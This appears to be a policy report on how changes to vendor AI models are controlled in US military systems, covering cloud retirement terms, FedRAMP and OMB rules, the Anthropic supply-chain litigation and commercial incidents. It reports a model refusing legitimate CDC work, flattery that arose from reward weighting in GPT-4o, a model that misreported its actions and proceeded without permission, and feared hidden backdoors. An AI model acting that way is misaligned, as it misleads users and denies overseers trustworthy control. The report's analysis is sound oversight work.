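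OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on the same day, and told customers to put their prompts in their own code. This should help with configuration control, because customers can then review prompts and track their versions along with the rest of the program.

The vendor's system prompt depends on how people reach the model. Anthropic periodically updates the prompt in its web and phone apps, but those updates don't apply to customers who connect their own software, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Staff who use GenAI.mil work in a chat app, so a prompt they did not write probably precedes their questions. An integrator that connects directly to a model has more control over the system prompt.

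### Microsoft's government regions

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Azure Government, the part for public agencies, doesn't offer preview models, which come with the shortest notice. Microsoft also makes a stronger promise than Anthropic does. It says that weights are fixed and that security patches to the serving software do not affect outputs, though this promise doesn't cover content filters.

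For standard deployments, meaning those without reserved capacity, a customer chooses among three upgrade settings, which Microsoft describes:

- **Upgrade when a new default appears.** Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice and then moves the deployment.
- **Upgrade when the current version expires.** The deployment stays put until retirement and then moves by itself.
- **Never upgrade automatically.** The deployment stops working when the version retires.

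The third setting may be the best for a targeting tool, even though it ends in an outage, because staff will notice a tool that returns errors but may not notice one that has started to leave vehicles off a list.

Customers can choose the setting separately for each deployment, so the three applications in the cautious-prompt example could each have had their own deployment and changed on different days. This would stage the release without requiring the customer to provide memory for a second copy of the model.

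The time available for staging is short, though. In its government clouds, Microsoft usually offers a single version of each model, and the old and new versions run side by side for only 30 days. GPT-5.1 shows what this means in practice. Microsoft plans to retire it in Azure Government on May 15, 2027, and the usual timetable, counted back from that date, looks like this:

1. Around February 14, customers can start testing the replacement in Microsoft's commercial cloud.
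2. By March 16, Microsoft emails the owners of active deployments.
3. Around April 15, the replacement opens in Azure Government, and a second warning is due.
4. On May 15, GPT-5.1 stops answering.

An agency that tests on sensitive reports can't use the commercial cloud, so it has about one month to test the replacement instead of three. It can also switch back to the old version for at most that month. The change proposal for the classified network included a promise to keep the old model for 90 days. An operator with its own copy of the weights can do that, but a tenant of Azure Government probably can't. If the replacement arrives late in the government cloud, Microsoft preserves the month by postponing the old version's retirement there.

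A contractor that tests in the commercial cloud may also be testing the wrong model. When Microsoft retired the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, it automatically moved standard deployments in the commercial cloud to GPT-5.1. It moved those in Azure Government to the older GPT-4.1, where a matching deployment was available. A contractor that spent March checking its prompts against GPT-5.1 would have learned little about how they would work on GPT-4.1, the model its military customer was about to receive.

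Microsoft customers with reserved capacity have to migrate manually. For everyone else, Microsoft schedules upgrades one region at a time, which staggers them somewhat. It can also retire a model early, with less notice than usual, if it finds a security or compliance problem.

### Amazon's and Google's terms

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells several companies' models through its Bedrock service. For models launched since September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. AWS never migrates a customer automatically. On the final day it removes the model from all regions, and further requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's vendor. An AWS customer is therefore less likely than a Microsoft customer to get a new model by accident, but more likely to have an outage.

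Once a model enters its notice period, existing customers may lose access to it after 15 days without use, which could undo a rollback plan. An operator who keeps the old version in reserve after switching should therefore send it a few requests every week. Some models have different terms. GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock follows OpenAI's retirement policy, including the exception for safety and compliance, and Amazon adds no minimum period of its own.

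New models can arrive late in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud regions for government. AWS (2026) announced GPT-5.4 there on June 3. The smallest GPT-5.4 model has a version date of March 17, which suggests a wait of about eleven weeks. By the end of May, OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.5 to its own customers. The delay gives other people time to find a new model's faults, but it is hard to reconcile with a 30-day target.

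Security approval adds to the delay when it covers models one at a time. The Department grades cloud services by "impact level", and level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) named four models that had reached levels 4 and 5 on May 23, 2025, including the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic announced that model's retirement less than three months later and shut it down on its own service in October. Anyone who started a long test program in May was therefore testing a model that Anthropic would soon retire, although Amazon sets its own dates and GovCloud customers may have kept the model for longer.

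Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version, and it blocks new access a month before retirement. Its general page on model versions lists no separate schedule for Gemini for Government, the edition on GenAI.mil, so military users can't assume that the commercial dates apply to them.

### FedRAMP's change notices

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, reviews the security of cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. It used to make providers ask for permission before a significant change, but in February 2026 it began replacing those requests with notifications. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) says this removes a major reason for building separate government versions of cloud services. Agencies might welcome that after the eleven-week wait for GPT-5.4. For services that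 are already certified, the new process is optional now and becomes mandatory on January 1, 2027, with a grace period.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into classes, and the provider decides which class applies.

| Class | Examples | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular patches, normal code fixes, performance tuning | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service, if no new service gets access to federal data | Within 10 business days after the change |
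| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that handles federal data in a new way | 30 and 10 business days before, then again after completion and after verification |

A fourth kind, a change in the service's certification class, needs a new assessment. Providers may also make emergency changes and send the paperwork later.

A new model is therefore normally an adaptive change, and an agency may first hear of it two weeks after it has gone live. FedRAMP's example covers adding a model but doesn't mention replacing the model behind an existing feature. Its closest example to that is replacing one component with an equivalent one, which is also an adaptive change.

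FedRAMP's rules do not mention system prompts. Its older guidance, which FedRAMP is phasing out, borrows a definition of a significant change as one likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture" of a system. The line in the cautious prompt neither exposed data nor weakened a password. A provider could reasonably decide that it wasn't a significant change, or that it was a routine improvement, and in either case would not have to notify anyone. FedRAMP exists to protect data, so this gap reflects the program's limited purpose more than a mistake in its rules.

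When a change does require a notice, the provider must include the reason for the change, its effect on customers, an analysis of business or security impact, and the name of the person who approved it. A military change proposal contains much of the same information, but the notice for a new model can arrive after the change has been made. Providers must also issue each notice in a machine-readable format, so an agency could set its regression tests to start automatically when one arrives. They must keep 12 months of notices, as well as records of how they classified each change.

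FedRAMP can require a provider to delay changes or get advance approval, but only under a formal corrective plan or another agreement. The Department itself grants its impact levels and could ask for earlier notice than FedRAMP does.

### What the White House asks vendors to disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, has issued two memoranda relevant to model changes. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, comes closer to what a tester would want because it encourages agencies to require that vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or restore the previous version if the new one falls short. Agencies should also "consider, where relevant," requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Each agency decides whether to impose these requirements.

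Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, and any independent evaluation must use the agency's own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. OMB suggests testing every three or six months. If a vendor released a model every two months and an agency tested every three, one version in three would be replaced before it was tested.

The second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, what the safety filters block, and any controls a reseller has added. In a footnote, OMB tells agencies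 to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds components.

The provision on system prompts comes close to the cautious-prompt case. OMB is particularly interested in prompts that tell a model how to respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and the order requires models to acknowledge uncertainty in that situation. A vendor might well add an instruction to do so in order to comply. An agency that had asked for the prompt when it signed the contract would know the original wording, but would learn of a later edit only if it had also asked for updates.

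Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB asks agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. It also advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights, whereas the Department's test manual for other kinds of AI tells testers to seek access to trained parameters. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

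Neither memorandum binds national security systems, which matter most here. Federal law defines these roughly as systems that handle classified information or serve intelligence, military command or weapons, with an exception for some routine administration. M-25-22 excludes AI bought as a component of such a system, as well as the intelligence agencies. M-26-04 exempts the systems too, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The memoranda may therefore cover office work on GenAI.mil, but almost certainly not Maven's targeting work. OMB justifies the exemption on the grounds that other policies govern national security systems. It cites the directive on autonomous weapons as one example, but that directive may not cover an intelligence summarizer either.

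### The Department's own agreements

For those systems, much depends on the contracts. Vincent reported in August that staff could use "approved versions" of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil. The report doesn't specify who approves versions, whether a new version needs a new approval, or who can order a rollback. The contracts may settle these questions, since a launch announcement wouldn't normally include such terms. The contracts would also be the natural place to implement the president's June instruction on material modifications.

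The clause on who controls the safety filters is likely to be the hardest to agree on. OpenAI has promised safeguards in both the model and the platform, but that doesn't settle who may change them. In its dispute with the Department, Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Department demanded access for whatever its leaders considered lawful, Vincent reports. A filter can enforce limits like those Anthropic wanted, and whoever runs it can tighten or loosen them in minutes without changing the contract or the model's weights. A vendor would want that power to stop misuse, but a commander would worry that a tool that worked in the morning could refuse a request in the afternoon.

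The speed of a rollback depends on the same question. In the cautious-prompt example, the operator deleted the line within minutes because the prompt was its own. If the caution had come from the vendor's filter, the operator would have had to ask the vendor to remove it, and the contract would have determined whether and how soon the vendor had to do so.

The public terms compare with military configuration management as follows.

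| Regime | Notice | Testing | Approval | Rollback | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own service | 6 months before retirement for main models, 3 for specialized ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Customer can compare versions until shutdown | Customer decides when to switch, up to shutdown | Until shutdown; possibly later with dedicated capacity | Public changelog |
| Anthropic's own service | 60 days before retirement | Customer can compare versions until retirement | Customer decides when to switch, up to retirement | Until retirement | Public list of retirements |
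| Google Cloud | Retirement date follows the next stable release | Customer can compare versions until retirement | Customer, unless the program uses a moving name | Until retirement | Public list of versions |
| Azure Government | 60 and 30 days before retirement; 2 weeks before a new default | About 30 days with both versions | Customer's upgrade setting | About 30 days | Customer can look up each deployment's version |
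| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days before removal | Customer can compare versions until removal | Customer migrates by hand | Until removal, if the customer keeps using the old model | Dates on each model's card |
| FedRAMP | New model: up to 10 business days afterward | Provider verifies the change | Normally none | No rule | 12 months of notices, plus classification records |
| M-25-22 | Agency should consider requiring it for new features | Agency's own hidden data | Agency may set a standard for new versions | Agency may require it | Vendor's test procedures, in the contract |
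| M-26-04 | Agency should consider requiring updated disclosures | Vendor's bias tests, on request | No rule for updates | No rule | Use policy and model summary |
| Military configuration management | Before the change, in a proposal | Tests named in the proposal | Control board | Return to an earlier baseline | Status accounting and audits |

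## Court evidence on who can change a model on a classified network

The best public evidence of what a vendor can physically do to a model already running on a classified network comes from litigation. Vendors' published terms describe what customers should expect but don't settle that question. In March 2026 Anthropic challenged the Department of War in two courts, and both sides had to tell judges, partly under oath, who can alter Claude after delivery and who checks a new version before troops use it.

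The dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Department would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems. Much of the litigation is about whether they did this to punish Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government. The government also needed a technical reason for calling the company dangerous, and it cited Anthropic's power to change its model.

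### The claim of live interference

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave that reason in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, three days after the announcements. Judge Rita Lin quotes it in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation. He also warned that Claude could drift, or "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic, and that the Department would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

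To switch Claude off or change it during an operation, Anthropic would need a connection to the network or somebody inside it, and the Department could prevent that by controlling access. Drift, as Michael described it, requires a model that keeps taking in new data from the vendor after installation. A hidden bias requires neither access to the network nor new data, because the vendor would build it in during training and the Department would install it with the model. Access controls would therefore not keep it out.

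Lin found little support for the memorandum. The administrative record, the file of documents on which an agency bases a decision, contains no explanation, even in outline, of how a backdoor would work. Before March 2 the Department had not identified Anthropic as a potential supply chain risk, although its own counterintelligence agency had spent 18 months vetting the company before granting it a top-secret facility clearance.

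### Anthropic's sworn reply

Thiyagu Ramasamy of Anthropic answered for the company under oath. In the sworn evidence that Lin summarizes, a new Claude model reaches a military system as follows:

1. Anthropic trains the model and provides it to the Department or to a prime contractor. Its role in deployment goes no further.
2. Cloud providers test the model's security and the Department evaluates it independently. Testers give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines from other models and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to feedback.
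3. After approval, the new model replaces the old one completely. Anthropic cannot update part of a Claude model in the way that a software company patches a program.
4. From then on the installed copy is static. It doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what staff type into it.

The military had used a special edition, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The commercial edition has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The monitor can't block or change an answer, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The company therefore had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions on military users and relied on the contract. Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that the company's lawyers likewise told the appeals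 court in April that no "kill switch" existed.

Anthropic had an interest in making these claims. But the government, its opponent in court, controlled the networks in question and could have contradicted it with access logs, contractor testimony or a technical expert. Lin describes the evidence on access as unrebutted and writes that the government backed away from its claim of backdoor access. The public is unlikely to get much better evidence about a classified system than an interested party's sworn account, undisputed by an opponent who was well placed to challenge it.

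The word "static" applies only to the model's weights, though. In the example of the cautious prompt, an operator changed targeting by editing the shared instructions, without any change to the weights. If Anthropic's account is right, Anthropic could not have made that edit on a classified network. The contractor, the cloud company and the Department's own staff still could, and the litigation barely addresses which of them controls the prompts, routing and serving software.

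A static model can also start to perform worse. If an adversary begins moving its launchers on a new kind of truck, a model trained on older reports may misjudge the new trucks even though nobody has changed its weights. This is a reason to keep testing a model that nobody has touched, though it differs from the drift Michael described because no new data has come from Anthropic.

Anthropic's account implies that a vendor that can't reach an installed model can't silently swap its weights, because someone on the government's side has to install any replacement. But replacing the whole model makes a simultaneous update more likely. If Anthropic trained a new version to correct one recurring error in intelligence summaries, every application using the same copy would get the new version, including anything else that had changed. The evaluations before approval help only if the testers try planning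 and targeting cases as well as summaries.

### From live interference to the next version

By the summer, the government's lawyers were instead arguing in a court filing that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change Claude before delivery, so that it followed the company's moral and policy views without the Department's knowledge. On this theory, Anthropic needs no access to a classified network, because the change is already in the model when the Department installs it.

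The two sides argued over this theory on July 30, when Lin heard their requests for summary judgment, a ruling on the written record without a trial. According to notes taken during the hearing by Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, James Harlow, for the Justice Department, said that the military needs the latest models and that each update gives the vendor another opportunity to add a guardrail without disclosing it. Harlow argued that a buyer can take a rifle apart to see whether it matches the specification but can't do that with a frontier model.

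Lin asked whether other equipment was really so different, since each shipment of drones could contain new software that makes them destroy themselves. Harlow answered that AI differs even from traditional software, because the models are too large and opaque for the Department to inspect in the same way.

Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, replied that this was true of every frontier AI company and therefore couldn't justify a label for one of them. He said the government cited Anthropic's control before deployment only after the company made clear that it had none afterward, and he took the shift as evidence that the official reason was a pretext. He added that a real saboteur would have promised the Department anything it wanted and then carried out the sabotage, instead of taking a public stand over contract terms.

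Lin also found the new theory inconsistent with the Department's negotiations. If the Department feared that Anthropic would secretly alter future models whatever its contract said, a signed contract would not have removed that fear. Yet Hegseth had threatened to apply the label specifically to get Anthropic to sign. Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day after the formal designation. He wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that day that "we are very close here".

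This is damaging evidence about the government's motives, but it doesn't make the later argument technically wrong. That argument is a better explanation of how a model's behavior can change than Michael's original one. It requires no secret connection and fits Anthropic's sworn statements, since a vendor that supplies a whole new model each time also decides how to train it.

Harlow argued that the risk was greater with Anthropic because the company had refused the Department's terms and one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The government saw this as a corporate moral judgment that Anthropic might build into a later version of Claude. Anthropic replied that Amodei had told the Department, before any of the sanctions, that the company did not object to that use. The public record doesn't show what the executive asked. If the question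 was whether Claude was reliable enough for the job, it would be a reason to trust the company more.

The technical disagreement is about what testing can find. If the Department's evaluations reliably expose unwanted guardrails, a new version from any vendor is a manageable risk, because the Department can refuse to install it. If they don't, changing vendors leaves the same weakness in place. Lin noted that the record contains no discussion of why tests before deployment would fail to catch drift or hidden biases. Harlow's comparison with the rifle is a partial answer, because it explains why inspectors can't just look inside a model, but people test many things they can't take apart. Experiments on hidden behavior are a better way than legal argument to learn how well testers do with a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances.

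### The health agency's refused prompts

The government's briefs repeatedly cite a real case of Claude refusing official work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the general commercial edition of Claude, which refused some prompts from its staff. Lin's account does not describe the prompts, but a disease agency has good reason to ask about dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons. The agency's legitimate questions may sometimes have resembled requests for help with such weapons.

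Harlow told Lin that the case showed what the Department feared, because a guardrail had stopped an agency from doing permitted work. In a war, he argued, a similar refusal could endanger troops and civilians. Lin pointed out that the CDC had been using a commercial model with restrictions. Anthropic had worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested that the CDC attributed the problem to malice or even negligence, or that it disliked how Anthropic resolved it.

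The case is good evidence that a vendor's safeguards can block legitimate government work. Neither side claimed that Anthropic had altered the model while the CDC was using it, so the case offers little evidence of interference. According to Lin, the agency had an edition that didn't suit its work. A configuration manager would therefore want the baseline to specify the edition, because a record that lists only "Claude" doesn't show whether the model has active safeguards.

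CDC staff could see the refusals and complain about them. A change that made a model give less weight to certain reports, with no visible sign, would be harder to detect. Harlow's worry about undisclosed guardrails makes more sense for that kind of change than for the refusals in the government's example.

Repair also depended on the vendor's help. On a classified network that help would take longer, because Anthropic can't reach the installed copy, either to interfere with it or to fix it. An operator could change a prompt or return to an earlier model, but if the refusals came from the weights of every version it held, the operator would have to wait for another version.

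### Two rulings under two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld a second supply chain label in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Hegseth had issued that label at about the same time as the first, but under a different law. Judge Neomi Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

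| | Lin's ruling, August 27 | Katsas's ruling, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on national security systems, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A 2018 law on federal purchases of information technology, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest kind of conduct covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Access to installed models | Anthropic has none | Not decisive, since Anthropic trains each new version |
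| Result | Anthropic won; label set aside | Anthropic lost; label upheld |

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had already told the appeals court that the two labels were "distinct agency actions". The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. A vendor that openly restricts its product may be a person manipulating how a product works even if it is not an adversary subverting a system.

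Katsas's opinion describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of written principles and refuse certain tasks, and notes that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' work more than once. His reasoning did not rely on a backdoor. When Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch", he answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior through training in each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

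This argument depends on the Department's need for new models. If the Department could keep a tested copy of Claude forever, the vendor's influence would end on the day of installation. But models become outdated, so the Department has to accept new ones, along with the vendor's choices. Hegseth's 30-day target increases this dependence because the Department has more new versions to accept and less time to examine each one. A slower customer would still need new models eventually, but could skip a version it didn't like.

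Katsas also held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though he did not doubt the company's good intentions. This is the sensible approach for anyone concerned with faulty updates, since the operator in the cautious-prompt example also meant well and the vehicles still disappeared from the target list.

However, it is a broad legal test for removing a supplier. Every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests, and every new version can change which ones. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Those descriptions also fit ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. In the case before Lin, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier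 than any other black-box model.

Henderson, in dissent, gave "manipulate" a narrower meaning. It appears in the law alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so in her view it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think that Congress meant to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes, and she warned that Anthropic's replacement could face the same choice between the Secretary's demands and a national security label. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the reverse of what her quoted words mean.)

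Her reading would give vendors a reason to disclose changes, because a company that disclosed a new restriction would be safe from the label, while one that hid it might not be. Under the majority's reading, disclosure doesn't protect a vendor, because even an announced restriction can deny the military a function. Supporters of the government would say this is right, since advance notice does little to help a commander whose tool refuses an order. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

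Both laws require the Secretary to determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Lin found nothing in the record about which measures the Department had considered. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor. He described that work fairly, but the Department had options besides examining every use or banning the vendor. It could have kept the installed version while it looked for another supplier, demanded a list of behavioral changes with each release, or refused any new version that failed its own tests.

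The administration itself introduced a milder measure soon afterward. According to Bot Mutiny, Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request for reconsideration on June 3. Two days later, the president signed his memorandum on material modifications. A contract clause implementing the memorandum can't expose a guardrail that a vendor conceals, but it would give the Department a say over every change it knows about.

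On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), predicted that it would probably grant the request because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing could change what counts as a supply chain risk, but it is unlikely to change the evidence about who can alter an installed model, because Katsas reached his result without finding that Anthropic could.

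### Replacing Claude across the Department

The Department carried out the change while the legal dispute continued. Its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all of the Department's systems and networks within 180 days, and extended the prohibition to defense contractors. The Northern District of California dates the order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny gives March 6. Either date puts the deadline at the start of September.

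This model change was far larger than a routine update. The president had announced it on social media, and different programs switched at different times. Palantir's work had moved off Claude "months" before September, according to Michael, while other programs were still using it. The Department never presented this as a staged release, but as in a staged release, a fault in a replacement model would not have reached every program on the same day.

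The Department missed its original deadline for the move. Harlow told Lin in July that the Department expected to finish by September 30, and Vincent reported in September that the move was about 90% complete for classified workloads on September 10, just over a week after the original deadline. Court orders may explain part of the delay. On March 26, Lin blocked enforcement of one label but left the Department free to move to other suppliers. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label. For several months, a program manager could therefore have found legal grounds for either hurrying or waiting.

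Public accounts describe only part of what people had to rebuild. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that partnerships had been frozen and workflows disrupted, and that their members would have to reengineer products to keep their military contracts. Some members' products included work done with Claude's help, and those members didn't know which requirements applied to that work. One Anthropic partner outside defense switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

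The change proposal in the earlier example shows some of the other work involved. A program that moves from Claude to another company's model has to rewrite prompts that its staff tuned to Claude and reset any cutoff that depends on the model's stated confidence. It needs a new baseline for its regression tests, because the old one describes a different model, and it may also need fresh security approval. Some of this applies to a new version from the same vendor, but a new vendor also brings its own safeguards, connections and terms of use. Almost seven months for the whole Department, if it did finish by the end of September, is therefore a poor estimate of how long an ordinary version update should take, though a better one of how long the Department would need to replace a vendor whose models had gone wrong.

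It is uncertain whether the migration finished. The last tenth can be the slowest, since programs tend to move their easiest systems first. In October, Palantir's technology chief said Anthropic's AI was in substance "already replaced", but that was a contractor's description, not an announcement from the Department that the last copy was gone. It is also unclear what counts as finished. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in the spring, while other offices were under orders to remove Claude.

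In September Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. The replacement of Claude supports his point, but mainly for emergencies. A program that already had a second model installed and tested could have switched in days, while one that had built everything around Claude had to start over. Contracts with eight suppliers don't fix this by themselves, because a second model helps in an emergency only if someone has already written its prompts, set its cutoffs and run the program's test cases on it.

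### What the evidence leaves open about other vendors

Anthropic's staff can testify only about what Anthropic can do. Their evidence concerns Claude models on military systems, which reached the Department through contractors' platforms. The CDC case shows that this evidence doesn't apply to all of Anthropic's products, because the commercial edition has live safeguards that Claude Gov lacks.

The court record also doesn't describe GenAI.mil, the portal with the most users, where Anthropic and the Department were discussing a deployment when their negotiations broke down. The record therefore doesn't show who operates the platform safeguards that OpenAI has promised for the portal. If OpenAI's own employees do, they could change what ChatGPT refuses without changing the weights. If a government office does, OpenAI may have as little access as Anthropic says it had.

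The government's concession before Lin concerned opacity, so it doesn't show what access other vendors have to their models. Two models can be equally hard to inspect while their vendors have very different access to them. To establish what Anthropic established, another vendor would have to state under oath whether its staff can log in to the servers, who can edit each system prompt and filter, and who installs new versions. The Department could ask for such statements in its contracts without waiting for a lawsuit. It could also check them against its own access logs, which neither side appears to have put before Lin.

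## Incident reports from commercial models

Little is public about how models on classified networks have behaved after a change. Much more is public about commercial services, because millions of people use them and report problems. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each publicly explained how a change to a working product made it behave badly. Only one of the cases below involved new model weights.

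### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company wanted the model's personality to feel more intuitive. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

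OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025). The faulty version had been in use for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

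The update was simultaneous, reaching everyone within two days. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it.

### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI refines a model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI hasn't published how it combines the signals, but a weighted sum illustrates how adding a signal can cause problems.

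Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on expected user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone would favor the frank answer. But if approval makes up 30% of the total, the frank answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 and the flattering one gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. Training then favors flattery, although nobody asked for it and the scores on the main signal haven't changed. OpenAI believes its changes together had this kind of effect and "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

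Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company also tested the combined model, so it can't blame the failure on an untested combination. The tests measured the wrong things:

- **Offline evaluations**, which run a model on prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness. The results were mostly good.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they concentrated on malicious users and on sensitive subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress.
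- **An A/B test** gave the new model to a small number of users and compared ratings, preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some of them thought that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

Nothing on this list measured sycophancy, although OpenAI already had a written rule against it. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has an entire section on sycophancy. A military board usually lacks such a specification. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

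The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just used as part of the model's training. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test of approval, so the good result added little independent evidence. The test was also poorly suited to detecting flattery, which can be pleasant at first and harmful after weeks of advice. OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback.

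The only remaining warning came from the expert testers, whose unease was vague. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good numbers and launched because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The decision was less careless than it now looks, since experienced testers probably have vague doubts about many releases that turn out fine. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days and tried to design a test for what was bothering the testers.

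A military program could easily make the same mistake. A planning assistant that praised every plan would get good ratings from planners and probably more use, and the Department's AI strategy directs the CDAO to measure usage, among other things.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also added sycophancy tests, planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

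There is some evidence that OpenAI has kept the first promise. In September 2026 it canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had regressed in two areas. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In April 2025, a poor result on deception would not normally have stopped a launch. However, GPT-6.1 Astra was a major release, whereas the GPT-4o fault arrived in an update that OpenAI considered too minor to announce.

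### Grok's instructions

xAI's two incidents in 2025 involved the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited its system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated things, such as business software. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the edit unauthorized and said that it had bypassed the company's review process. It didn't name the person or explain how they got around the review. Grok itself produced replies blaming a "rogue employee", but these are not evidence, since the bot may simply have been repeating what people on X were writing.

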